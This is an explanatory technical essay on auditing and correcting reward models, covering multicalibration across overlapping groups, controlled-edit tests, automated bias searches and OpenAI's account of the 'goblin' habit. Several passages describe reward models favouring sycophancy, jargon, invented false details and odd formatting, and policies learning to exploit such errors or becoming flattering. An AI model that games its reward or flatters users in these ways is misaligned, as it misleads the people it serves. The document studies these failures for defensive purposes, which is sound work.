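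Labels for a rare context are expensive only if they come from a random sample of traffic. Frick and colleagues estimate that a stable ranking of chatbots for one category takes 3,000 to 5,000 votes. SQL database queries make up 0.6% of Chatbot Arena's prompts, so collecting that many votes from random traffic would require about a million votes in total. A developer with its own logs can select the SQL conversations first and pay to label only those.

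The developer can save more by selecting pairs in which the feature differs. If the feature differed in every pair, the 415 in the table would fall to about 104. Similarly, when Movva and colleagues learned individual annotators' tastes, conversations with the largest feature values improved predictions faster than randomly chosen ones. Selecting pairs by their features or scores does not bias the regression if its formula is right, but selecting them by their labels does. The developer still needs a random sample from each context to measure the average calibration gap there.

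## Calibration across overlapping groups

Suppose a user writes a long message in Spanish asking what to do about their symptoms. The conversation belongs to three groups (medical, long and Spanish), and the reward model could be miscalibrated on any of them. The per-context regressions put each conversation in a single context, so the developer would have to pick one of these groups or treat every combination as its own context. With 50 topics, 5 languages and 3 ranges of length, there are 750 combinations, and 20,000 labelled pairs would give an average of about 27 each.

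If the developer keeps the three classifications separate, there are only 58 groups. The same labels provide an average of 400 pairs per topic, 4,000 per language and 6,667 per range of length, because every pair counts in three groups. But the developer can no longer correct each group independently, since changing the predictions for Spanish conversations also changes those for some medical ones. Multicalibration requires predictions to be calibrated in all these groups at once, and there is an algorithm for achieving this.

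### The definition

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration to prevent a kind of discrimination. In its example, a lender gives every member of a disadvantaged community the same low probability of repaying a loan. If that number equals the community's average repayment rate, the prediction is calibrated for the community, but it is far too low for the members who would repay. Multicalibration therefore requires calibration for every subgroup that a simple rule could pick out from the data.

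For a reward model, let p be the predicted probability that people prefer the response it scores higher. Let y be 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. The developer chooses a collection of groups and divides the predictions into bands, such as 65–75%. The model is multicalibrated with tolerance α if, for every group and every band,

|average of (y − p) over the group's pairs in that band| ≤ α

If the only group is the whole data set, the condition is ordinary calibration. At the other extreme, if every possible pair is its own group, the condition requires perfect predictions, which no one can learn from a limited sample. The formal definition exempts a small fraction of each group, because some bands contain too few pairs to check.

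A weaker condition, multiaccuracy, requires only that the average prediction is right in each group. A reward model could meet it in medical conversations even if its predictions are 15 points too high when it is confident and 15 points too low when it is less confident.

### The algorithm on a small table

*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple version of the algorithm. In the steps below, a cell is one group within one band, its share is the fraction of all pairs that fall in it, and its gap is the average of y − p.

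1. Round every prediction to the nearest value on a grid.
2. Find the cell with the largest share × gap².
3. Add the gap to every prediction in that cell, and round again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until, for every group, the sum of share × gap² over its bands is at most α.

In this version α limits squared gaps weighted by size, so it isn't the same number as in the definition above.

The invented table has 1,000 pairs, and the reward model predicts 70% for each. The developer has named two groups, medical and Spanish. The example skips the rounding to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

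| Conversations | Pairs | People agreed | Start | After update 1 | After update 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither medical nor Spanish | 500 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Medical, other languages | 200 | 64% | 70% | 56% | 56% |
| Spanish, other topics | 200 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Medical and Spanish | 100 | 40% | 70% | 56% | 40% |

People agreed with the reward model on 168 of the 300 medical pairs, or 56%. The gap is −14 points, so share × gap² is 0.3 × 0.14² = 0.0059. For the 300 Spanish pairs, the agreement rate is 60% and share × gap² is 0.3 × 0.10² = 0.0030. The medical value is larger, so the first update lowers all medical predictions to 56%.

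The Spanish pairs are now in two bands. The prediction for the 200 on other topics is still 70%, which is right. The prediction for the 100 medical pairs is 56%, but people agreed with the reward model on only 40% of them, so their value is 0.1 × 0.16² = 0.0026. The second update lowers their prediction to 40%. A prediction below 50% means that people usually prefer the response with the lower score.

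After this, the predictions for medical conversations in other languages are 8 points too low. They were set to 56%, the average for all medical pairs, but the second update removed the pairs that had pulled this average down. The value is 0.2 × 0.08² = 0.0013, and a third update would raise these predictions to 64%, which would make every row correct.

A regression with one shift for medical conversations and one for Spanish conversations would have done worse. The best-fitting shifts are −12 and −6 points. They make the model multiaccurate, since its average prediction is correct for both groups, but it still predicts 52% for medical conversations in Spanish, which is 12 points too high.

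The choice of tolerance α also matters, because the algorithm weights each gap by the size of its cell. With α = 0.003, it would have stopped after the first update and left a 16-point error in the overlap. In general, a gap as large as √(α / share) can remain. At α = 0.001, that is 10 points for a cell with 10% of the pairs and 32 points for a cell with 1%. A developer worried about rare contexts should also check the unweighted gaps.

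### Why it stops and how much data it needs

Every update replaces a prediction with the rate at which people agreed. This lowers the mean squared error, the average of (y − p)², by exactly share × gap². The error starts at 1 or less and can't fall below zero, so the updates have to end.

With about 1/α bands, a group whose total error still exceeds α must have at least one band that contributes about α² or more. Each update removes at least that much error, so there can be at most about 1/α² updates. Rounding can undo part of this progress, and Detommaso and colleagues give a bound of 4/α² that allows for it. At α = 0.01, this is 40,000 updates in the worst case.

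Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the number of labels needed grows at most in proportion to

log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

where α is the largest gap allowed and γ is the share of the smallest group. Going from 100 groups to 10,000 only doubles this figure. Halving the size of the smallest group multiplies it by 2.8, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45. The formula is an upper bound with an unspecified constant, so it is more useful for comparing designs than for planning a budget.

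The logarithm appears because the chance of a badly misleading average falls exponentially as a cell gains pairs, so a modest increase in pairs per cell is enough to cover many more cells. The Bonferroni correction from the previous section shows the same pattern. A developer needs about 96 pairs to estimate one agreement rate to within 10 points with 95% confidence. Doing this for 200 cells at once takes about 335 pairs per cell, and for 2,000 cells it takes about 445 per cell.

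Adding a band requires more labeled pairs than adding a group, because existing labels can be reused for a new group, while each new band splits every group's pairs into smaller cells. With five equally full bands, each group needs 1,675 pairs to have 335 in each cell.

The algorithm also chooses each cell after it has used the labels for earlier updates, which makes overfitting more likely. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues address this with techniques from differential privacy, which limit how much the result can depend on any single label. A developer can also test the final predictions on new pairs, as with the per-context regressions.

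### Stopping at the audit

A developer who only wants to find errors can compute the gap in every cell once and change nothing. The output is a list of the worst cells, with the number of pairs, average prediction, agreement rate and standard error for each. Because the developer chooses the cells before looking at any labels, the standard corrections for multiple testing apply.

In the invented table, this audit would show that the reward model is 14 points too high on medical conversations and 10 points too high on Spanish ones. It would not show that all of the Spanish error comes from Spanish medical conversations. When two of the worst cells share many pairs, the developer should add their overlap as a group and check it separately.

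### Confidence scores for language models

In 2024, Detommaso and colleagues used multicalibration to predict whether a language model's answer to a question was correct. They tested four open models on six sets of questions. Each model labeled its own answer true or false, and the probability it gave to "true" was the initial score. The researchers fitted corrections on 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest.

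They formed groups by clustering the questions on their embeddings together with the initial score, and by self-annotation, in which a language model assigned each question to listed categories such as medicine or mathematics. An answer could belong to several categories.

The basic algorithm overfitted. On all six data sets, its mean squared error on new questions was higher than that of a pooled correction that ignored the groups. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, the error was 0.305 for the initial scores, 0.252 for the basic algorithm and 0.230 for the pooled correction.

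The researchers then changed the algorithm in three ways. The new version corrected all predictions above or below a threshold instead of one narrow band, fitted a line instead of a constant shift, and stopped when a correction did not reduce the error on a validation set or affected too few examples. The wider bands helped most. The revised algorithm reached an error of 0.225 on MMLU, but a logistic regression with one coefficient per group did about as well, at 0.224.

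The pooled correction achieved most of the reduction in average error, and the groups mattered more for individual topics. For ethics questions, the mean squared calibration error was 0.178 at first, 0.070 after the pooled correction and 0.019 after the revised algorithm. The square roots of these figures put the typical gap between confidence and accuracy at about 42, 26 and 14 points. The revised algorithm had the lowest error of all the methods on 10 of 16 topics, but the pooled correction was better on four, including religion and political science.

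### Biases of language model judges

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies multicalibration to human preferences. A judge here is a general language model instructed to compare two responses. Judges tend to favour responses that are longer, appear in a certain position, or come from their own family of models. The paper treats each bias as miscalibration in a group. For example, if a judge favours length, its predictions will be too high for pairs in which the first response is longer.

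The system, CallM, starts from the judge's stated probability that people will prefer the first response. It computes embeddings of the two responses, subtracts one from the other and compresses the result. An existing multicalibration program, MCGrad, then uses these numbers and the judge's probability to find groups with systematic errors, without needing labels for which responses are longer or which model wrote them.

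The researchers tested CallM on five sets of 709 to about 73,900 pairs, with an open model from Meta as the judge. In each group, they sorted the pairs by predicted probability and kept a running total of label minus prediction. If the predictions are calibrated, the total only drifts at random, but a run of overconfident predictions steadily lowers it. The group's error is the distance between the total's highest and lowest points, and dividing that distance by the drift expected from chance shows whether the error is significant. This method doesn't divide the predictions into bands, and a developer could also use it in an audit.

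CallM reduced the median error by about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. Methods designed for particular biases reduced it by at most 36%, 22% and 31%. CallM learned from human labels, which gave it an advantage over most of these methods. But in all 14 combinations of data set and bias, it also beat methods that used labels to fit a single pooled correction, so the labels alone don't explain the result.

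The researchers also gave CallM the groups explicitly, and the errors fell further in almost every case, by an average of 32% for length. The embeddings may not have represented length well, which would explain why giving the length groups explicitly helped. Even with the groups given, the position error was still 12.5% on the smallest data set, compared with 2.5% and 2.6% on the two largest.

The judge's accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average. A correction changes accuracy only when it moves a prediction across 50%, as in the second update of the invented example. The paper proves that such corrections raise accuracy overall if the new predictions are far enough from 50% to outweigh the remaining calibration error.

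Like the regression weights, CallM's corrections don't establish whether the feature that defines a group influences the judge.

### Errors that cancel within a topic

Grouping answers by subject can miss calibration errors that depend on the response. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found an example in a small model's answers about computer security. They had already corrected the confidence scores of the model, Qwen3-8B, by topic. For answers with scores between 70% and 80%, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, which looks well calibrated.

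They then split these answers by the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Accuracy was 50.0% when the reasoning treated several answers as plausible and 90.6% otherwise, but average confidence was about 76% in both groups. The true size of the accuracy gap is uncertain, because the published percentages imply that the groups had only 34 and 53 answers, respectively, and the researchers picked the example as an illustration.

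The main experiment tested whether such groups help in general. Another language model answered ten yes-or-no questions about each chain of thought, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or corrected an earlier claim. The researchers fitted corrections using different groups on four question sets. The table gives the mean squared error on new questions.

| Groups used for correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
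|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| All answers as one group | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

As in the 2024 study, a pooled correction produced most of the improvement. Adding the reasoning groups to the topics lowered the error by a further 4.5 to 15%. On three of the four data sets, the reasoning groups alone did better than the topics alone, but they could still leave individual topics poorly calibrated. On PopQA, the calibration error in the worst topic was 0.192 with reasoning groups and 0.090 with topic groups.

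Fedorova and colleagues repeated the test on a safety task in which people labelled responses as safe or unsafe. With five extra questions about safety reasoning, adding the reasoning groups lowered the error from 0.107 to 0.102, but the calibration error in the worst topic rose from 0.068 to 0.106. A better average can therefore still come with a worse result in one context.

If a reward model overvalues length, its opposite errors can also cancel within a topic. A developer can expose them by adding two groups, one for pairs where the higher-scoring response is longer and one for pairs where it is shorter.

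### From judges to reward models

None of the three studies tested a reward model. Detommaso and colleagues predicted whether answers were correct, and Fedorova and colleagues predicted whether answers were correct or safe. The CallM experiments are closer to reward modeling, since they involved predicting which of two responses people prefer.

An audit carries over easily to reward models because it requires only a probability and a human label for each pair, and the reward model's predicted probability can replace the judge's stated confidence. The gains may be smaller than CallM's because preference training already pushes reward models towards calibration, at least on data like the training set.

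Corrections are harder to carry over to reinforcement learning, which needs a score for each response. Multicalibration corrects probabilities for pairs, and the corrected probabilities may not match any set of scores. Suppose the model predicts 70% for A over B and 70% for B over C. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives 84% for A over C. If A is much longer than C, a correction for large differences in length might lower that prediction to 60% and leave the other two unchanged. No scores for A, B and C can produce all three numbers. The developer would have to change the scoring function, for example by adjusting the weight on length or by training on new pairs from the worst cells.

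### Groups and data outside the guarantee

The guarantee covers only the groups in the collection. If nobody included medical conversations in Spanish, the algorithm can stop while the reward model is still badly wrong on them. CallM proves that the remaining bias on an unlisted group is small if the embeddings capture either who belongs to the group or how the judge errs on it. It also constructs cases in which the embeddings capture too little of both, and the bias remains even though the judge is perfectly calibrated with respect to all the information available to the algorithm.

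Adding more groups can increase the error. Fedorova and colleagues give an example with three equally common cases whose true rates are 100%, 0% and 60%. With one group, the algorithm predicts the first two exactly. When they add a group containing all three, the largest available update changes every prediction to 80%. The tolerance is loose enough for the algorithm to stop there, leaving a larger error than with one group.

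The guarantee also applies only to data like the labelled pairs. Fedorova and colleagues tested this by fitting topic corrections on PopQA, where Qwen3-8B answered 21% of the questions correctly, and applying them to MMLU, where it answered 83% correctly. The corrections raised the mean squared error on MMLU from 0.233 to 0.432. Corrections fitted to the reasoning groups raised it only to 0.240. Fitting corrections to one product's conversations could similarly make a reward model worse in another product.

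Reinforcement learning also changes the data. Detommaso and colleagues warn that their guarantee doesn't hold for prompts designed to defeat the predictor. Training a policy has a similar effect when the policy moves towards responses that score highly only by mistake. Fedorova and colleagues avoid this problem by never using their corrected scores for training. A reward model's scores are used to train the policy, so the developer has to collect labels on the new policy's responses and repeat the audit.

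## Testing single features with controlled edits

A regression on natural responses can show that responses with some feature score too high, but not that the feature is the reason. Suppose a reward model ignores bullet points and adds 1.5 to the score of any complete answer, meaning one that covers everything the user asked. If 80% of answers with bullet points are complete and 40% of answers without them are, the answers with bullet points will score 1.5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.6 higher on average. A regression would attribute the 0.6 to bullet points unless it also included completeness.

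A controlled edit tests whether a single feature, such as bullet points, affects the reward model's score. The developer rewrites a response's bullet points as prose, keeps the content the same, and scores both versions. Any difference in score must come from the edit, because nothing else in the input has changed. The method's main weakness is that the edit may change more than the bullet points.

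The difference in score isn't necessarily an error, since people may prefer bullet points. The developer therefore asks people to choose between the two versions, and compares how often they choose the edited one with how often the reward model scores it higher.

### Five features tested against human choices

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, by which they mean many general claims in place of a few specific ones. GPT-4o answered each query and then rewrote its answer to have more of the feature. A rewrite can leave traces of its own, such as smoother wording, so GPT-4o then rewrote the edited version to take the feature out again, and the researchers compared the two rewrites. If the feature adds t to the score and the traces add e, the original and the first rewrite differ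 by t + e, but the two rewrites differ by

(t + e) − e = t

as long as both carry the same traces.

The study used 100 queries per feature. The queries for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy. For vagueness, they mostly used questions about language-processing research. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. For vagueness, three of the researchers did the judging, so they knew what the study was testing.

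The researchers computed two figures for each feature:

skew = share of pairs in which the edited version scores higher

miscalibration rate = share of pairs in which the reward model and the human majority choose different versions

The miscalibration rate measures how often people and the reward model disagree. It doesn't use predicted probabilities, so even a calibrated model can have a high rate. For example, if people and the model each choose the edited version in 34% of pairs, independently of each other, they disagree on 2 × 0.34 × 0.66 ≈ 45% of pairs.

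Four reward models trained on the same preference data disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average. The disagreement rate was lowest for structure, at 13 to 15%. It was about 41% for sycophancy and above 50% for vagueness and jargon. The reward models chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, while people chose it in 20.9%. If these choices were independent, they would differ in about 49% of pairs, so the reward models were no better than chance at recognising which answers the jargon had improved.

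The results also show how misleading natural responses can be. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response was structured, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. In the edited pairs, the reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about equally often. Comparing the models' choices with the training pairs alone would have made the models seem to greatly exaggerate people's preference for structure. People had chosen the response with jargon in 54.4% of the training pairs where only one had it, far more often than in the edited pairs. The prompts and annotators also differed between the two data sets, and Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people notice a feature more when it is isolated.

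To reduce this disagreement, they selected training pairs in which neither response had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. Average disagreement fell to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores barely changed. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in disagreement |
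|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from zero. The reward models had not overvalued structure or sycophancy compared with people, so there was nothing to correct. The new pairs always put the feature in the worse response, so the reward model learns to score the feature lower whether or not people like it. A correction that suits most contexts could therefore make the reward model less accurate in a context where people want lists.

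### Repeating the test in each context

A developer can make the same edit in several contexts and test whether the reward model's error differs between them. No published study appears to have done this with human judgements, but the statistics are standard. For each context, the developer computes

gap = average predicted probability for the edited version − share of people who prefer it

In an invented example, the developer edits 200 answers in each of two contexts so that they agree more with the user.

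| Context | Predicted | People chose it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship advice | 70% | 55% | 15 points |
| Coding | 60% | 57% | 3 points |

Each gap has a standard error of about 0.5 / √200 = 3.5 points. The gaps differ by 12 points, with a standard error of √(3.5² + 3.5²) = 5 points. A difference of 2.4 standard errors would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

The developer can conclude that the contexts differ only if the difference between the two gaps is itself significant, even when one gap is significant and the other isn't. If the gap in coding were 6 points, it would not be significant, but neither would the resulting 9-point difference between the contexts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points, the developer needs about 392 edited pairs in each context.

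With 40 contexts, one test can cover all of them:

Q = Σ (gap in context c − average gap)² / (standard error in context c)²

The average gives more weight to gaps that are estimated more precisely. If the true gap is the same everywhere, Q will be around 39 and will exceed 54.6 only 5% of the time. A larger value means the contexts differ, and partial pooling can then estimate by how much.

Scoring the edited versions needs no human labels, so a developer can score them in every context and then collect labels where an edit's effect on the score varies. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) reports such variation in Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which came last in the competition of Luo and colleagues but led RewardBench 2. Of the seven kinds of formatting tested, only bold text raised the score on 512 varied prompts, but lists also raised it strongly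 on 64 requests for everyday how-to guides. People may well want lists in a how-to guide, so this effect isn't necessarily a mistake, but the test on varied prompts didn't reveal it.

A rough calculation shows why broad tests miss such effects. Suppose lists raise the score by 1 in how-to guides, which make up 5% of prompts, and have no effect elsewhere. If the score differences have a standard deviation of 2, the average effect measured on 512 mixed prompts will be about 0.05 with a standard error of 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero. On 64 how-to prompts, the measured effect will be about 1 with a standard error of 0.25.

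### Searching for unknown biases

The tests so far need someone to name the feature. Wang and colleagues automated this step and ran the search separately in 20 topics, because a reward model's preferences may differ between them. For each topic, they generated prompts and repeated a loop:

1. Several open language models answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. A language model reads the answers with their scores and proposes features that are more common in the high-scoring ones.
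3. Another language model makes minimal edits to add each feature to existing answers.
4. The reward model scores both versions, and a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chooses between them.
5. The search keeps the features that the reward model favours and the judge dislikes, asks a language model for variations on them, and returns to step 3.

For a feature A, the loop tracks two quantities:

R(A) = average of (score with A − score without A)

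J(A) = share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with A, counting ties as half

A feature counts as a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5.

After further checks, 17 candidates from 7 topics remained, and the researchers tested them on new prompts. Three language models from different companies made the edits, in case one of them had a quirk that affected the score. Of the three resulting p-values for each candidate, the researchers doubled the middle one, which tests whether the effect holds for at least two of the three editors, and multiplied the result by 17 to correct for the number of candidates. For example, p-values of 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.3 give 2 × 0.0002 × 17 = 0.0068, which is below their threshold of 0.01 even though one editor's edits showed no significant effect. Ten of the 17 candidates passed for both the reward model and the judge.

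The strangest finding came from questions about political events and politicians. One of the sampled answers contained a typo, and the idea developed over several rounds of the search.

| Feature | Average change in score | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|
| Minor spelling errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

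Extra spaces also raised the score in most, but not all, of the other topics that called for a conversational answer in plain text.

A policy may never learn to exploit this bias. At β = 0.1, a reward difference of 0.41 multiplies the odds of a response by exp(4.1), or about 60, but this makes little difference if the starting policy almost never writes triple spaces. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that it is hard to predict which biases will matter during training.

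The search found a more worrying preference on questions about made-up events, where the reward model favoured answers with a short invented quotation from an official. The researchers then tested a broader feature, specific but false details about the event, and found that adding them raised the score by 2.52 on average. For a typical pair, that corresponds to a 93% predicted chance that people prefer the false version, but the judge preferred it only 16% of the time. Invented quotations were only a special case of the problem, so a developer should read the edited pairs before deciding what to correct.

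The search can also miss biases. When the researchers planted known biases in a reward model, the proposal step found them less reliably when very few or nearly all of the sampled answers had the feature. Later rounds can reach rarer features, and a search with five rounds did better than a single round with the same number of candidates, but the researchers ran each version only once.

### From single explanations to recurring preferences

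*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from pairs of responses that a reward model has already scored. A language model, the explainer, proposes features that might account for the difference in score, and an editor tests each feature in both directions. Adding the feature to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower its score. The researchers then train the explainer to favour explanations that pass both tests.

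They tested explainers for three reward models, on 300 new pairs each. After training, 38 to 48% of the explanations passed both tests, compared with 35 to 38% for explanations from GPT-4o. If irrelevant edits moved the score up or down at random, about 25% would pass. Since most of the trained explainers' explanations still failed at least one test, developers shouldn't trust a plausible explanation without testing it.

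To find general tendencies, He and colleagues generated explanations for 100 pairs scored by one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. They clustered the explanations by similarity, then used language models to summarise the clusters and merge them into 15 recurring preferences. One is for direct answers with little digression, and another is for answers that add background beyond the question. Both could be true if they apply to different conversations, but the list doesn't show when each one holds. The researchers also told the language model to drop patterns specific to one task or subject, but a developer looking for errors in particular contexts would need those patterns. The developer could group the explanations within each context and leave out that instruction.

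The researchers also used the explanations to correct reward models. In pairs where RM-Mistral-7B disagreed with people, they found six suspicious preferences, including padding and needlessly precise statements of uncertainty. Like Bharadwaj and colleagues, they added these features to rejected responses and trained the model on the new pairs. Accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to such tricks, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. But training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain did not depend on finding the biases. The results for the other two reward models were similar in this respect.

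### Imperfect edits and biased judges

Edits often change more than the intended feature. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example of added length, a sentence about exercise also gains technical vocabulary and a recommendation of 30 minutes a day. People might like the recommendation and dislike the vocabulary, and neither reaction would be about length. The paper also gives the same instruction for removing structure as for removing sycophancy. This may be only a printing error, but if the researchers used that instruction to remove structure, some of the supposedly unstructured answers may have kept their lists.

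He and colleagues give an example involving correctness, in which a user asks why cattle can fly and the lower-scoring response includes a confused remark that cattle have wings. To test whether the reward model prefers direct answers, the editor added an opening sentence saying that cattle cannot fly. The score rose from 0.30 to 3.03, but the edit also made the response clearer about the facts. When the editor took a correct response and moved its direct answer to the end, the score fell by only 1.3.

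Using several editors helps if they make different mistakes, but they may share some. Wang and colleagues had a language model rate how well each edit left everything else unchanged, and most edits scored 9 or 10 out of 10. A developer should also check that the edits change length and content by similar amounts across contexts. Otherwise, a difference between contexts may only mean that the edits were cleaner in one of them.

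A language model judge makes the search cheap, but the search can't find biases that the judge shares. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three such judges chose the more sycophantic version in about 75 to 85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time. With such a judge, J(A) for sycophancy would be well above 0.5, so the search would discard sycophancy no matter how strongly the reward model favoured it.

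The judge can also reject features that people like. One of the 17 candidates was a suggestion that users distressed by a conspiracy theory speak to a mental health professional. Some people might find this patronising, but others might welcome it. Wang and colleagues removed candidates they did not consider undesirable, but they did not test the rest on a panel of users. A developer can use a judge to shorten the list of candidates and then collect human labels for those that remain.

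### Biases that follow one internal direction

Once controlled edits have identified a bias, a developer may be able to remove it without retraining. A reward model first turns the prompt and response into a vector h, and then computes the score from h. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, look for a direction in that space that represents the unwanted feature. They average the vectors of responses with the feature, subtract the average for responses without it, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p, which they remove from every vector:

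new h = h − (p · h) p

If h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), for example, p · h is 3 and the new vector is (0, 4).

The tests covered five reward models, mostly on questions with known answers, so the scores were compared with correctness rather than human preference. Removing a direction reduced biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty and, for some of the models, the position of an answer in a list. Before the correction, starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. An older model gave higher scores to long answers, while several recent ones penalised length so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% without correction and 69.3% with the length correction.

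This method did not fix sycophancy. The researchers took only questions that a reward model got right on its own and added a wrong suggestion from the user, which led the reward models to favour the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement did not reduce this without also reducing agreement with correct suggestions or causing other problems. The researchers also found no simple correction for a weak tendency to reward or penalise the writing styles of particular language models.

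The same removal applies to every conversation, so it can't suit two contexts that need different corrections. The examples used to find the direction also matter. Fein and colleagues used mathematics problems to find their main length direction, but built a new one to select among answers to general prompts.

### What happens after one bias is corrected

A correction can also cause a new problem when the policy trains on the corrected reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model with reinforcement learning and a length penalty:

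corrected reward = reward − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

With the length penalty's weight λ set to 4 or 8, responses became shorter as intended, but the policy also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty (λ = 0), confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused both changes. The researchers ran each setting with four random seeds, but used only one policy and one reward model.

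This can happen even if the reward ignores confidence. In an invented example, the starting policy tends to hedge in long answers and sound confident in short ones. All four kinds of answer in the table get the same reward until the developer adds a penalty of 0.2 for long ones. At β = 0.1, the penalty multiplies the odds of a short answer by exp(2), or about 7.4.

| Answer | Starting policy | Best policy under the penalty |
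|---|---|---|
| Long, hedged | 40% | 10% |
| Long, confident | 10% | 2% |
| Short, hedged | 10% | 18% |
| Short, confident | 40% | 70% |

The share of confident answers rises from 50% to 73%, although nobody rewarded confidence. If the reward model also favours confidence, the shift will be larger.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of test responses aren't enough to distinguish a successful correction from one that overcorrects or moves the problem to another feature. This holds even if the developer knows the true reward of every test response, because the test set doesn't show which responses the new policy will write. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases and found none that reported enough evidence to confirm success.

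They recommend testing a correction with at least two starting policies, either by training them or by selecting the highest-scoring of several responses. The developer should then measure correctness and changes in length, confidence and sycophancy in the new responses, separately for each context, since an average across contexts could hide the damage.

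## Cases from deployed assistants

Developers often learn of a possible reward error when they notice something odd in the assistant's responses, and they then have to work out whether a reward encouraged it. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of three such behaviours: a habit of mentioning goblins, excessive agreement with people who ask for personal advice, and an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. The companies published a direct comparison of reward scores only for the goblin habit.

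### Creature words in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked its responses for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include those words. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not look especially alarming at the time. A word can still be rare after a 175% rise, which could take it from 4 responses in a million to 11.

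With GPT-5.4, the company and its users noticed a larger increase, and OpenAI found that the words were especially common among users who had chosen the assistant's "Nerdy" personality. The system prompt for this personality told the model to be playful and to avoid taking itself too seriously. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so its share of the mentions was

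66.7% / 2.5% ≈ 27

times its share of the traffic. The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3% of mentions, which means that "goblin" was about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as elsewhere.

The change also differed among the other personalities. According to PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'*, mentions rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by 3,881% for Nerdy, 737% for Quirky, 265% for Friendly and 64% for the default personality, and fell for Efficient and Professional.

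Clustering the traffic by topic might have missed this pattern, because people can ask a nerdy assistant about anything and the mentions of goblins would have been spread thinly over physics, history and cooking. Sorting by the chosen personality probably divided the traffic better.

A playful system prompt encourages odd metaphors, so the concentration could have come from the prompt alone. To check whether the rewards contributed, OpenAI used Codex, its coding assistant, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

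If the words had no connection with the score, about half of the datasets would lean that way by chance. A figure of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets, 16 of them positive. Tossing a coin 21 times produces 16 or more heads only 1.3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation unless the datasets overlapped heavily. But the percentage doesn't show how large the advantage was, because a tiny difference in a dataset counts as much as a large one.

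Comparing outputs for the same task holds the prompt constant but not the rest of the response. Playful answers are more likely to mention a goblin, and the reward was supposed to favour playful answers, so answers containing "goblin" could score higher because they are playful rather than because of the word. The policy would pick up the habit either way, since training that reinforces a playful answer also reinforces the words in it. Replacing "goblin" with "bug" in otherwise identical responses would show whether the reward favours the word itself. If it does, the developer can correct that and keep the playfulness.

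OpenAI also did not report how people who chose the Nerdy personality felt about goblins, and it concedes that a single goblin could be charming. The audit is good evidence that the reward favoured answers with creature words, but we can't tell from it whether the reward favoured them more than those users would have. OpenAI does not specify whether the score came from a reward model trained on preference pairs or from a language model that followed written grading instructions.

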